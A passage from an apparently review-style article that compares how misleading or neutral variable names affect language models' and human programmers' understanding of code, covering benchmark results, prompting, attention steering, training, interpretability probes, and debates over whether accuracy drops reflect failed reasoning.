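| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0 | 44.0 | 34.2 | 37.6 | 33.0 | 0.36 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 6.0 | 4.2 | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 4.6 | 0.30 |
| **Other models** | | | | | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.6 | 23.4 | 12.4 | 16.8 | 19.8 | 0.08 |
| CodeLlama 7B | 12.4 | 13.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 11.4 | 0.02 |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 9.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 12.4 | 12.2 | 0.10 |

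The best model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, lost 12 points under misleading names. The students lost only 2.4 points, but the interval around that estimate extends to a loss of about 15, so their true loss could be as large as the model's. The comparison therefore can't show whether the model depended on names more than the students did.

For JavaScript alone, the results suggest that neutral names affect students more than the model. Misleading names lowered scores by similar amounts, from 58% to 38% for the model and from 43% to 26% for the students. Neutral names lowered the students' score to 21% but left the model's at 58%. The interval for the students' 22-point loss is about 5 to 39 points. The model may not need helpful names but still be misled by false ones. However, this rests on ten functions, and the students may by chance have received harder functions in the neutral version.

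The choice of prompt had a very large effect on some models' accuracy. Phi-4 Mini got none of the 20 original functions right when asked only for the output. When given a worked example and told to trace the code line by line, it got 13 right, or 65%. Its average of 6% on the original code therefore mostly reflects how the researchers prompted it. SmolLM3-3B was right in 39% of all its runs but in 50% of those where it gave a final answer, so more than a fifth of its runs ended without one.

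The prompt also changed the measured effect of misleading names. With the simple prompt, SmolLM3-3B scored 25% on both the original and misleading versions of the programs. With the worked example, it scored 55% on the original version and 25% on the misleading one, a loss of 30 points. Each score comes from only 20 answers, so the exact effects are uncertain, but averaging over prompts clearly hides how much they vary.

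To compare models with people, a tester should choose one main prompt before seeing the results. The prompt should resemble the question people saw, give the model room to work through the program, and include a worked example only if the people had one. The tester can then use results from other prompts to check how much the conclusion depends on that choice.

### Whether the same items are hard

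The table reports rank correlations. For each one, the researchers ranked the items by the students' accuracy and by the model's, then measured how well the two orders agreed. A value of 1 means the orders are the same, and 0 means they have no relationship. The published p-values are consistent with about 100 items, one for each version of each function.

All four reasoning models had correlations significantly above zero, and none of the other three did. This doesn't show that every reasoning model differs from each of the other three, since the gap between Qwen3-0.6B (0.30) and DeepSeek-Coder (0.10) could easily be chance. The items are also not independent. Five versions of one function share its algorithm and input, so 100 items carry less information than 100 separate functions would.

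The programming language may explain part of the pattern. Students did much better on Python than on JavaScript (46% against 27%), and all four reasoning models also did better on Python, to varying degrees. CodeLlama and DeepSeek-Coder did slightly better on JavaScript, and Llama only slightly better on Python. The difference between languages would produce some correlation between a reasoning model's results and the students' across the whole set, even if their results were uncorrelated within each language. Calculating the correlations separately for each language would remove this effect.

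The student data are noisy, so the correlations probably understate any real agreement between students and models. With about six answers per item, chance alone typically moves an item's measured accuracy by 20 percentage points. If the items' true difficulty for students also varied by about 20 points, even a model that matched it perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.7.

Phi-4 Mini has the highest correlation even though it was right only about 4% of the time. Its percentages imply 106 correct answers out of 2,500, and 41 of those came from the one prompt that combined line-by-line tracing with a worked example. Le and colleagues take the high correlation as a sign that even weak reasoning models find the same things difficult as people do. But the correlation may mean only that the model's few correct answers were mostly on short or simple items, which students also found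 easier.

More importantly, none of these correlations measures whether renaming affects people and models in the same way. The long chain of sums in `fibfib`, for example, is the same under any names, so anyone who works through it step by step is likely to find it hard. Functions like this can produce a correlation even if names affect neither group. A better test would calculate how much renaming changes accuracy on each function, for people and for the model, and then correlate the changes. That would need far more than six human answers per item, because the difference between two noisy figures is noisier than either figure alone.

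### Shared difficulty and shared method

Two solvers can find the same problems hard while solving them differently. A long multiplication takes more work than a short one whether someone does it on paper or with an abacus. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), a study of content moderation decisions, also notes that correlations in difficulty do not establish any connection between the algorithms people and models use. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, argue for shared mechanisms in everyday reasoning, but following a program is a different task.

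One prompt used by Le and colleagues asked the models to keep a key in memory while predicting the output, which hardly changed their accuracy. A similar task would probably hurt people's accuracy, because they need the same limited memory to keep track of variables. The models can refer back to the key in the prompt, so the instruction may not have burdened their memory at all.

Comparing the models' wrong answers with the students' would give better evidence. If a model made the students' typical mistakes on `fibfib`, such as answering 12 or 15, more often than other mistakes of similar size, it would be more likely to share part of their method. Le and colleagues scored answers only as right or wrong, so their results can't show whether this happens.

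### The experts who improved under misleading names

Le and colleagues also report that no model reproduced the "expert" students' rise from 40% to 56% under misleading names. They see this as a gap between how models reason and how experts understand code.

The expert label depends on a student's experience in the language of the question, so 15 of the 50 students counted as experts for Python and 11 for JavaScript. Only six were experts in both, and the other experts counted as intermediates or beginners in one of the two languages. The published percentages imply that, with misleading names, the experts got 11 of 16 answers right for Python and 4 of 11 for JavaScript.

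The experts' 15-point improvement could be chance, given the wide interval reported earlier. It is also one of many comparisons the researchers could have picked out across three levels of experience and four changed versions. The other students fell from 40% to 33% over the same two versions, so the experts' change was about 23 points better, but a rough 95% interval for that difference runs from −5 to 50. The programming language may also have contributed, since students as a whole improved on Python under misleading names and most of the experts' answers to the misleading version were about Python.

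Of the seven models, only DeepSeek-Coder improved with misleading names, rising from 9.4% to 13.4%. It improved by the same amount with neutral names, however, and was wrong most of the time in every version. The other six models lost between 0.2 and 12 points. To test whether skilled programmers resist misleading names better than models do, researchers would need to recruit professionals and measure their skill directly.

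### Length of reasoning as a stand-in for time

Many human naming experiments measured how long people took, while tests of models mostly measure accuracy. Timing the models would not make the results comparable. MIT News' *The cost of thinking* explains that a model's processing time depends more on the computer it runs on than on the effort a problem requires. In the 2025 experiment the article describes, Andrea de Varda and colleagues instead counted the tokens that reasoning models wrote before answering.

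*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) reports correlations between the number of tokens DeepSeek-R1 wrote and people's response times on seven kinds of problem, ranging from arithmetic to puzzles with coloured grids. None involved reading code. The correlation averaged 0.57 within each kind of problem and was 0.97 between the averages for the seven kinds. The lower figure is the relevant one for a renaming test, where every item is the same kind of problem. At that correlation, the length of the model's reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in people's times.

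Critics have questioned what even this relationship means. Models can write at length about trivial sums such as 2 + 2, which may be a habit of style, and the written steps may differ from the computation that produces the answer. Hu and Wang tested two models at low, medium and high effort settings and found that the correlations with human times barely changed. On arithmetic, however, the settings also barely changed how much the models wrote, which weakens this evidence. Their stronger evidence is that harder arithmetic, such as sums with more numbers, led to longer reasoning in 47 of 48 comparisons.

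How a model learned to reason also seems to affect how closely the length of its reasoning tracks the time people take. The best model in the comparison with students is a distilled model, which learned by imitating the reasoning of the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested six such models, including this one, in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*. The average correlation between reasoning length and human time was 0.34 for the distilled models, 0.64 for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.53 for similar models that had not learned from its reasoning. A tester should therefore not assume that the length of a distilled model's reasoning reflects human effort.

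Renaming can change the length of the code, which is another problem. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) removed the effect of item length before comparing people with models, because length had a correlation of 0.67 with people's response times. In a renaming test, a model might also repeat the new names as it reasons. If each new name takes three more tokens than the old one and the model writes names 30 times, its reasoning grows by 90 tokens with no extra steps. One remedy is to convert the names in the written reasoning back to the originals before counting tokens.

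Le and colleagues measured reasoning length on a separate set of 50 problems in five versions, using nine models and no human participants. Accuracy was lower on questions that prompted longer reasoning (a correlation of −0.52), probably because harder questions need more steps and also cause more errors. Once the researchers accounted for the problem and the model, wrong answers were not significantly longer than right ones, so length is a poor guide to whether a particular answer is wrong.

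Renaming had little effect on the length of the models' correct answers. They averaged 911 tokens on the original code, 925 with neutral names and 962 with misleading names, an increase of at most 6%. The students took a minute longer on the changed versions, an increase of more than 40%. The two sets of figures come from different programs, and the models' averages leave out the problems they failed. Even so, there is no sign here that renaming added as much work for these models as for the students. A direct comparison would use the students' times and the length of each model's reasoning on each version of the same 20 functions.

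### Confident mistakes

Misleading names might also lead people and models to make confident mistakes. Le and colleagues tested this in models by averaging the log probabilities that a model gave to the tokens it wrote. They called a wrong answer highly confident if this average was at least one standard deviation above the usual level for that model and condition.

Confidence in wrong answers was higher with misleading names than with neutral ones on 24 of the 50 problems and lower on 26, so misleading names did not generally make wrong answers more confident. To find when confident mistakes were most common, the researchers looked at how far the new names were in meaning from the old ones and how much of the model's uncertainty fell on the names as it wrote its answer.

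When both measures were in the top fifth, 10% of answers (8 of 80) were confident mistakes, compared with 5% (10 of 202) when both were in the bottom fifth. Accuracy was 21% in the first group and 32% in the second. Le and colleagues describe the combination as a distinct kind of failure, but these counts are small. If the answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference in confident mistakes runs from −2 to 12 percentage points. A problem that appeared many times among the 80 answers could also strongly influence the result.

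The confidence measure has a flaw. Accuracy fell sharply among the answers with the highest measured confidence, and the researchers suggest that the models had got stuck repeating the same text. Each next word in such a loop is easy to predict, so a high score there doesn't show that the model is confident in its answer.

There is no matching human result either. Nguyen and colleagues did not record confidence, and a quick wrong answer may be a guess rather than a confident mistake. A tester could compare confident mistakes by asking both people and models to rate how sure they are, then checking whether the confident wrong answers are the ones the names suggest.

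### Surprise in models and in brains

*How do Humans and LLMs Process Confusing Code?* (Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues, 2025) compares people's and models' reactions to code instead of their answers about it. The study used short Java snippets containing "atoms of confusion", valid constructions that people often misread. One example is `int R = 3 + V1++;`, which uses the old value of `V1` in the sum and then adds 1 to `V1`. The clearer version does this in two statements.

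One study measured a model's surprise by calculating how improbable Qwen2.5-Coder-32B found each token, given the code before it. A token that the model gives a 1% chance has a surprise score (perplexity) of 1/0.01, or 100. For people, the study used existing recordings of electrical brain activity from 24 programmers, combined with eye tracking. It looked for a signal that researchers associate with an unexpected but plausible continuation, which appears 400 to 800 milliseconds after a person first looks at the relevant code.

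In the confusing versions, constructions that were less predictable to the model tended to produce a stronger brain signal (a correlation of 0.47). In the clear versions, the correlation was only 0.05. With 72 pairs of snippets, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also reports very similar results for several smaller models.

This is good evidence that people and models react to some of the same unusual code. Both may do so because they have seen some constructions far more often than others, and a simple count of how often each construction occurs might predict the brain signal too. The model also never had to work out what the code did, so the experiment doesn't show that it reaches an answer as people do, or even that the code confused it rather than just surprising it.

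The experiment provides even less evidence about renaming. The programs used names such as `V1` and `R` throughout, so the researchers did not vary how informative the names were. When they searched for confusing code automatically, they excluded regions containing only identifiers, because a name is nearly always hard for a model to predict before it has much context. In a renaming test, a new name such as `var4` would also be hard to predict when it first appears, whether or not the model later understands how the program uses it.

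### Predicting what programmers will answer

If a model could predict people's answers accurately, researchers might use it to estimate a human baseline without recruiting participants. *Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 that other researchers had trained further on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The paper used data from nine published studies of how people understand code, and compared Centaur with the original Llama.

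For each question, the researchers gave the models the instructions, the code and the same participant's earlier questions and answers. They scored each model by the probability it assigned to the participant's next answer, even when that answer was wrong. Centaur did better than Llama in seven of the nine studies. Its average score corresponds to a probability of about 20% for the participant's answer, compared with 16% for Llama. The improvement is reliable but small, at about 0.17 standard deviations.

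Just over half of the roughly 25,500 answers were ratings of how readable code looked, which measure opinion rather than understanding. The researchers also removed parts of the input to see which mattered. In five studies, mostly about predicting output, both models did much worse without the code. In the other four, removing the code alone made relatively little difference, so the models could often predict an answer without seeing the program.

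The only study on names, the brain-scan work by Siegmund and colleagues, is one of those four. Centaur gave the participants' answers a probability of about 63%, compared with 54% for Llama and 50% for a guess between yes and no. Most of the questions asked whether two pieces of code were similar, and only 42 of the 420 asked about output. This result therefore can't show that Centaur has learned how names affect the way people read code.

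Centaur also predicts only answers, so it can't supply the response times that a comparison with human naming experiments often needs. Because it was trained to imitate people, its success is no evidence that ordinary models use the same methods as people. Before using it in place of human participants in a renaming test, researchers would need to check that it predicts how people's answers change when only the names change. They could start with the students' 600 answers, although six per item would leave a wide margin of error.

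## Finding the cause by prompting, training and looking inside the model

Suppose a model predicts that the misleading version of the running example returns 9. It may have relied on the name `find_maximum` because it couldn't follow the loop, or it may be able to follow the loop but have relied on the name instead. The wrong answer and the score are the same in either case.

An intervention can help show whether a model that answered wrongly could have done the task. The tester keeps the program and its misleading names but changes something else, such as the instructions or the model's internal activity, and asks again. If the model now reliably gives the correct answer, 3, it could already do the task. This inference holds only if the intervention didn't supply part of the solution, for example by hinting that `maximum` is really a counter. If the model still fails, that is weaker evidence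 that it can't do the task, because a different intervention might have succeeded.

### Warning the model about the names

Shen and colleagues tried two kinds of prompt on their summarising task. In one, they gave the model examples of renamed code with correct answers. In the other, they warned it that the names might have been altered and told it to replace them with neutral ones before answering.

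The prompts hardly changed the scores on original code but raised several of the scores under misleading names. Without the prompts, the gap between original and misleading names was 6.0 points of word overlap for GPT-3.5-turbo and 5.4 for DeepSeek-Coder-V2. Shen and colleagues plot the new scores without giving exact figures, but they say that even with the best prompt, both models scored lower under misleading names than they usually did with neutral names. The remaining gaps were therefore at least about 3.8 and 4.0 points.

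A prompt can't restore information that was only in the names, so it shouldn't be judged by whether it closes the whole gap. For GPT-3.5-turbo, only the 2.2-point difference between neutral and misleading names measures the harm done by misleading names, and the best prompt seems to have recovered about half of it. That suggests the model could summarise some of these programs better than it first did.

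Oddly, replacing the names first did not raise the score all the way to its level with neutral names. One possible reason is that the misleading version was still in the prompt. A tester can avoid this by having an ordinary program replace the names beforehand.

More elaborate prompts do not reliably help with neutral names either. In *Readability-Robust Code Summarization via Meta Curriculum Learning*, Zeng, Chai and colleagues (2026) scored code summaries out of 100 for similarity in meaning to a reference summary. The table shows DeepSeek-V3's results.

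| Prompt | Original names | Neutral names | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request | 62.9 | 53.1 | 9.8 |
| Three worked examples | 60.8 | 53.4 | 7.4 |
| Questions about the code first | 59.5 | 49.5 | 10.0 |
| Criticise and revise the summary | 56.7 | 46.4 | 10.3 |

The worked examples narrowed the gap mainly by lowering the score on original code. On summaries, the reasoning model QwQ-32B lost 9.4 points, compared with 12.0 for a similar model without reasoning training. In the output-prediction experiment by Lam and colleagues, QwQ-32B and two other reasoning models lost almost nothing. We would expect this contrast if much of the loss in summaries comes from missing information, which reasoning cannot restore.

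Having the model restore the code itself gives clearer evidence of ability. Wen and colleagues looked at translations that GPT-4.1 got right from the original code but wrong from the protected version. When it restored the protected code first, it got 70% of them right. It had no outside help, so the protected code must have contained enough information for it to succeed. However, a second attempt without restoring the code might also have corrected some of them. Restoring the code also introduced errors into 8% of the translations that GPT-4.1 had got right from both versions.

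### Steering attention towards the relevant code

As a language model writes each token of its answer, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to 1. CodeSteer, the method in *Post-Hoc Attention Steering of Large Language Models for Robust Code Understanding*, changes these weights without retraining the model or editing the program.

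1. A program analyser finds the parts of the code that both depend on the input and affect the answer, along with the conditions that control them. If the running example also added up the prices but never used the total, the analyser would leave those lines out.

2. CodeSteer gives the tokens in the relevant parts higher relevance scores, which also add up to 1.

3. In some of the model's later layers, it selects about a quarter of the attention heads, choosing those that already give the most weight to relevant code.

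4. While the model writes, CodeSteer multiplies each weight in those heads by the token's relevance score, raised to a power that sets the strength of the steering. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1. As the answer grows, it can also favour recent tokens.

Suppose a head gives an unused line a weight of 0.8 and a relevant line a weight of 0.2, and the unused line has a relevance score of 0.2 and the relevant line 0.8. With a power of 1, multiplying each weight by its score gives 0.16 for both lines, so each has a weight of 0.5 after rescaling. False names inside relevant lines still receive attention, because the method favours relevant lines without singling out names.

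The researchers tested CodeSteer on true-or-false questions about a program's output, where random guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct first answers, averaged over renaming, added dead code, flattened control flow and indirect function calls. As a control, they tried a prompt that told the model to focus on the same relevant tokens.

| Model | Programs | Original | Obfuscated | With prompt | With steering |
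|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HumanEval-X | 76.5 | 64.0 | 73.0 | 77.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | CruxEval-X | 83.1 | 71.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | HumanEval-X | 77.7 | 68.3 | 65.9 | 74.9 |
| DeepSeek-6.7B | CruxEval-X | 79.0 | 66.9 | 70.4 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HumanEval-X | 94.6 | 85.3 | 86.8 | 93.5 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | CruxEval-X | 92.1 | 86.5 | 89.4 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | HumanEval-X | 90.3 | 80.2 | 68.0 | 87.3 |
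| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | CruxEval-X | 91.6 | 81.1 | 79.7 | 86.2 |

Steering helped in all eight rows. The prompt helped in five and hurt in three, so telling a model what to attend to was less effective than changing its attention directly.

The researchers report results for renaming alone on only one model, Qwen2.5-7B. Renaming reduced its accuracy on HumanEval-X from 76.5% to 40.2%, and steering raised it to 78.3%. On CruxEval-X, renaming reduced accuracy from 83.1% to 74.5%, and steering raised it to 85.5%. Steering did not change the renamed code, so the model could answer many questions that it had been getting wrong.

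However, 40.2% is worse than guessing, which suggests the model was doing something other than losing track of the program. Responses with no clear answer were much more common among its wrong answers, so steering may have helped partly by getting it to finish in the required form. Steering also raised the share of correct answers on obfuscated code that included written reasoning, from 71% to 76%.

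Two further controls would make the cause clearer. Steering towards randomly chosen lines of code would show whether the choice of lines matters, and steering on the original programs would show whether the method improves code reading in general. It may do so, because Qwen2.5-7B did better on renamed code with steering than on the original code without steering.

The benefit of steering depended on the kind of edit. On small sets of 20 programs each, steering raised accuracy from 63.8% to 71.3% when the code had decoy branches and from 67.5% to 74.6% when it had rewritten loops. It made no difference when the edits rewrote arithmetic or swapped the two branches of a condition, because the difficulty there is inside a single expression and knowing which lines matter is little help.

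CodeSteer's analyser also picks out the relevant lines for the model. The recovered answers are therefore evidence that a model can work out the result when directed to the right code, but it might not have found that code without help.

### Training on renamed code

Training can teach a model something new, so an improvement afterwards doesn't show that the model already had the ability. Training can show whether a model has learned to rely less on names in general or has only become used to one kind of replacement.

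Shen and colleagues trained three small models to summarise code with original names, with neutral names, or with an equal mixture of both. The training data contained no misleading names. The table shows the models' word-overlap scores out of 100.

| Model | Names in training | Original | Neutral | Misleading | Gap, original to misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | Original | 19.5 | 13.8 | 9.8 | 9.7 |
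| | Neutral | 18.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 | 4.7 |
| | Mixed | 19.3 | 15.9 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| CodeT5 | Original | 22.6 | 16.8 | 11.7 | 11.0 |
| | Neutral | 20.9 | 19.2 | 15.0 | 5.9 |
| | Mixed | 22.7 | 19.3 | 12.3 | 10.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Original | 22.2 | 13.6 | 12.3 | 9.9 |
| | Neutral | 20.7 | 17.9 | 16.0 | 4.8 |
| | Mixed | 21.3 | 17.8 | 13.2 | 8.2 |

Training only on neutral names roughly halved the gap. Most of the improvement came from higher scores under misleading names, though scores on original names also fell by 1.0 to 1.8 points.

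Mixed training raised scores on neutral names by about as much, but carried over poorly to misleading ones. The gap between scores on neutral and misleading names grew, for example from 3.9 to 5.5 points for CodeBERT. The model probably learns to manage without names only when it sees a placeholder such as `var0`, which is clearly uninformative, and a misleading name is an ordinary word with no sign that it is false.

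The same problem could affect *ObscuraCoder* (2025), which trains models on pairs of original and obfuscated programs. *More Context, Mixed Results* (2026) reports that the models learn to convert each version into the other, and that each placeholder shows what kind of name it replaces. It also reports finding no publicly available trained versions of the models, so other researchers can't easily test them with misleading names.

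Zeng and colleagues report that training a model on both original and renamed code improved its summaries of both. Each training step starts with original code, then uses copies with only the function names replaced, and then copies with all the identifiers replaced.

Another approach gives the model information about the program's structure that does not depend on its wording. *Bridging Code Graphs and Large Language Models for Better Code Understanding* (2025) adds a graph of the program to its text. With random names in the test programs, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on text alone lost 15.2% of its summarization score, while the version with graphs lost 0.3%. This is encouraging evidence that robustness can carry over to new names, but random names are an easier test than names that contradict the code.

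Designers can also make a model ignore variable names. *Names Don't Matter* (2026) describes a 2023 design by Ankner and colleagues whose output provably stays the same when variables are renamed. Such a model would pass a renaming test even if it followed programs poorly, and it could not benefit from good names.

### Detecting what a variable does

Researchers can also look for signs that a model has identified what the code does, regardless of its answer. Vasson and colleagues looked for the eleven variable roles in Sajaniemi's classification. In the running example, `price` is a "walker" because it moves through the items of a list, and `previous` is a "follower" because it takes its values from `price`. A variable that adds up data is a "gatherer".

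They used probes and sparse autoencoders. A probe is the kind of simple classifier described earlier, which turns a model's activity at one token into a score for a role. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites this activity as a combination of a few features chosen from thousands, then rebuilds the activity from them. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable. One feature in Gemma 3 4B responded to code that keeps the smallest value found so far, but also to a sentence about finding the lowest fares, so it was not specific to a variable's role.

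The researchers ranked variables that had a role against variables that did not. They also edited programs to remove a role, for example by changing `total += result` to `total = result`, and tested whether the original scored higher than the edited version. Chance accuracy is 50% in both tests.

| What the classifier reads | Role against no role | Original against edited |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activity | 91% | 81–88% |
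| Activity rebuilt by the autoencoder | 86–88% | 74–78% |
| 64 features together | 85–88% | 72–75% |
| The best single feature | 72–78% | 62–71% |

Neutral names barely affected the probe on the model's activity, so the probe relied mostly on something other than the variable's name. A classifier that saw only the code's text scored 75% on the edited pairs, so the model's activity added some information beyond that text.

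The probe responded to edits less strongly than these rankings suggest. Its score usually moved in the right direction, but often not far enough to change its yes-or-no answer, and it still assigned the old role to 68–71% of the edited variables. The labels were also imperfect because a program assigned them. When a human annotator checked 660 variables, 86% of the roles the program had assigned were right, but it had found only 68% of the roles the annotator identified.

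The probe's accuracy also depended on where in the code it was applied. It barely distinguished the original from the edited version at the variable's own name (50–59% accuracy), because a model processes code from left to right and had not yet reached the rest of the statement. Its accuracy was 86–92% at an extra mention of the variable inserted afterwards.

### Whether the model uses what a probe can read

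A probe can find information that the model never uses in its answer. To test whether the model uses it, researchers have to change that information and see whether the output changes to match.

Vasson and colleagues tried this while models wrote short programs, by adding or removing the autoencoder features associated with a role. Removing a feature often made the role disappear from the program, but usually also broke the program. In Gemma 3 12B, the role disappeared in 131 of 187 cases, and only 15 of those programs passed their tests. Across three models, the rate of successful changes was at most 3.7 percentage points higher than with randomly chosen features, and every interval included zero. This way of changing the features is crude, so they may still play some part in ordinary code.

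Even disabling part of a model may reveal little about its answers. In *Beyond Syntax*, North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo found attention heads that carry information from a declared type, such as `int`, to the variable's name. When they switched these heads off in Llama 2 7B, a probe's accuracy at identifying types in Python fell from 100% to 55%. This shows how the type information reached the variable, but they measured the drop with the probe and did not ask the model to use the type.

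Activation patching directly tests how a model's internal activity affects its answer. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used it on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote pairs of short Python programs that differed in a word or two, such as "even" and "odd" in a name or comment, so that the wording in one version contradicted its code. They ran a model on both versions, copied its activity at one token and layer from one run into the other, and measured how far this moved the model's preference towards the answer from the run they had copied from. A score of 0 means no movement and 1 means a complete switch.

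Copying the activity at the changed word had a median effect of about 1 in the early layers, as expected, since this is almost the same as changing the word. Copying the activity at the last token also had an effect of about 1 in the late layers, where the model's answer is nearly determined. The more informative result is that copying the activity at a few tokens between the two had a median effect of 0.52 in the middle layers.

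One of these tokens was the `0` in a program's check for whether a number was even. The `0` was the same in both versions, but the word "odd" changed how the model represented it, and that change pushed the model towards the wrong answer. So a false word can affect how a model reads the operations as well as its final choice between name and code. Abdelsalam and colleagues kept only pairs that produced a conflict in at least one of the models, so their results can't be used to estimate how often this happens in ordinary programs.

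## Whether a drop after renaming is a failure to reason

Researchers broadly agree that new names change some models' answers, but they disagree about whether this shows a failure to reason. There are four main positions:

- **Strict invariance:** a system that reasons about code should give the same answers whatever the names are.
- **Names as evidence:** using names is sensible, and a model goes wrong only when it trusts a name over the code.
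- **Human parity:** a drop is no special defect if people's accuracy falls by as much.
- **Faulty test:** the drop comes from the experiment, for example from strange tokens, short answer limits or memorised questions.

### Strict invariance

Le and colleagues take this position in *When Names Disappear*. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025) go further in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?* They argue that current models lack stable reasoning about what programs do, and that making models larger or training them on more code won't fix this.

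The best argument for strict invariance is that a procedure that follows Python's rules never uses the meaning of a name such as `price`. If an answer changes with the name, it must therefore depend on something other than those rules.

Orvalho and Kwiatkowska give the example of a function that starts with a set containing the number 1, adds numbers until the set has `n` members, and returns their sum. If `n` is 1, the loop never runs and the function returns 1. SemCoder, a small model trained to describe how code executes, gave the right answer and explained it correctly. After the researchers renamed the set from `arr` to `eAJMfVcq`, SemCoder got the answer wrong.

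The example also shows a weakness in the argument, because SemCoder can hardly have worked out the answer from `arr`, which is short for "array", the wrong word for a set. The random letters may just have made the code harder to follow. Le and colleagues are milder in their conclusion than in their analysis, describing results on tasks about behaviour as largely stable, except where the names carry meaning that matters.

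### The same effect in logic

Psychologists have long studied a test similar to renaming. Whether an argument is valid depends only on its form, so replacing its terms should make no difference. Suppose that all students read, and that some people who read write essays. People often conclude that some students write essays, which doesn't follow because the essay writers might all be non-students. They are much less likely to accept the same argument with "are professors" in place of "write essays".

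Such differences are called content effects. In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) used new problems to look for them in people and several language models. On simple comparisons, such as what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, content had no significant effect on accuracy in either group. On syllogisms, which draw a conclusion from two premises, both groups were clearly more accurate when the logical answer agreed with common beliefs.

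The hardest problem Lampinen and colleagues used was the Wason selection task. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The participant must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on the back. The answer is D and 7, because only a D without a 3 would break the rule. Earlier studies found that people do much better when the rule is about the legal drinking age. In one study they cite, even academic mathematicians solved the abstract version, with letters and numbers, less than half the time.

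Lampinen and colleagues suggest that abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree, and sensitive to content, in both people and models. If so, a system can fail the strict test and still be able to reason. This view avoids the odd conclusion that mathematicians can't reason. The wrong answers still count as errors, though, and similar content effects may have different causes in people and models. On the card task, the larger models were generally more accurate than people and made different mistakes.

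Content effects can also nearly disappear when a model writes out its steps. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested this with 1,280 syllogisms. When Qwen3-14B answered directly, it recognised 97% of valid arguments with true conclusions but only 61% of those with false conclusions. When it wrote out its steps, the figures were 95% and 92.5%.

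The researchers also calculated the difference in models' internal activity between statements the models judged true and statements they judged false. Adding that difference to a model's activity while it assessed an argument could change its verdict from invalid to valid. This is good evidence that the models' judgements of truth affected their judgements of logic. A model that can assess an argument's form can therefore still be swayed by its content when it answers at once. The small drops in reasoning models' scores after renaming fit this pattern.

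### Names as evidence

Shen and colleagues come closest to the second position. They point out that names usually describe what code does, so a model that learns from real programs should learn to use them. They care whether a model relies on names less when the names are missing or conflict with the code.

A calculation shows why trusting a name can be reasonable. Suppose that 99% of functions called `find_maximum` return a maximum and the other 1% count rises. A model reads the loop in one of them and concludes that it counts rises. It reaches this conclusion 95% of the time when the function really counts rises, and 2% of the time, by mistake, when the function really returns a maximum. The odds that this function returns a maximum are

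0.99 × 0.02 : 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.0198 : 0.0095,

or about 2 to 1, so the model should still believe the name. If it made that mistake only 0.1% of the time, the odds would be about 1 to 10, and it should believe the code.

How much a model should rely on names therefore depends on how well it reads code. A model that answers 9 in the running example may be giving the names a sensible weight but misreading the loop. In that case, telling it to ignore names would remove useful evidence without helping it read the loop correctly.

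The reply is that the code determines the output, so a model can resolve an uncertain reading by going through the loop again. It is also hard to say how much trust in names is too much. Shen and colleagues define the fault as disproportionate sensitivity to names but don't specify what would be proportionate. Their strongest evidence is therefore the directional result, in which some models chose the right description under neutral names and the wrong one under misleading names.

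In ordinary programming, when a function's name and code disagree, the mistake may be in the code. A careful programmer asked what `find_maximum` returns would answer 3 and add that the function doesn't do what its name suggests. A tester could also record whether a model points out the conflict, which accuracy scores don't measure.

### Human parity

The case for human parity draws on a broader complaint about double standards. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* argues that critics scrutinise machines' performance but pay little attention to how they choose and score the human comparison. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human ability.

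*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies this to grammar tests, where people's mistakes are often attributed to passing distractions while models have to be nearly perfect. If a passing distraction can excuse a person's mistake, a similar difficulty might excuse a model's. If people's mistakes reflect their real ability, the comparison should include them too. Either way, it would be unfair to treat the same drop after renaming as a slip in a student but as proof that a model can't reason.

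A fair comparison also requires preparing models and people equally. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* describes grammar experiments in which Andrew Lampinen did this by giving the models a few examples.

Researchers can also equalize preparation by giving people less of it. In *Are Language Models Worse than Humans at Following Prompts?* (2023), each person answered a single test question, and any screening questions came afterwards. Models did worse than these people when given no examples, but largely matched them when given a few. The researchers concede that testing people without practice is rather contrived.

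In the renaming experiments, too, people and models may have been unequally prepared. Each student in Nguyen and colleagues' study answered 12 questions in a mixture of versions, so many had probably seen strange or false names before the last page and had a chance to learn that names were unreliable. The models that Le and colleagues later tested on the same functions started fresh with each question. A fairer test would give both groups the same warning and practice programs, or give each person only one question.

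The main objection to using human parity as the standard is that an error is still an error when people make it too. A calculator that was wrong as often as someone doing sums by hand would be useless. Shen and colleagues note that developers are considering models for code review and for finding security flaws, where a wrong answer can have serious consequences. Many people may also rely on the same model, so one misleading name could cause the same error in many places. An attacker who found such a name could keep using it.

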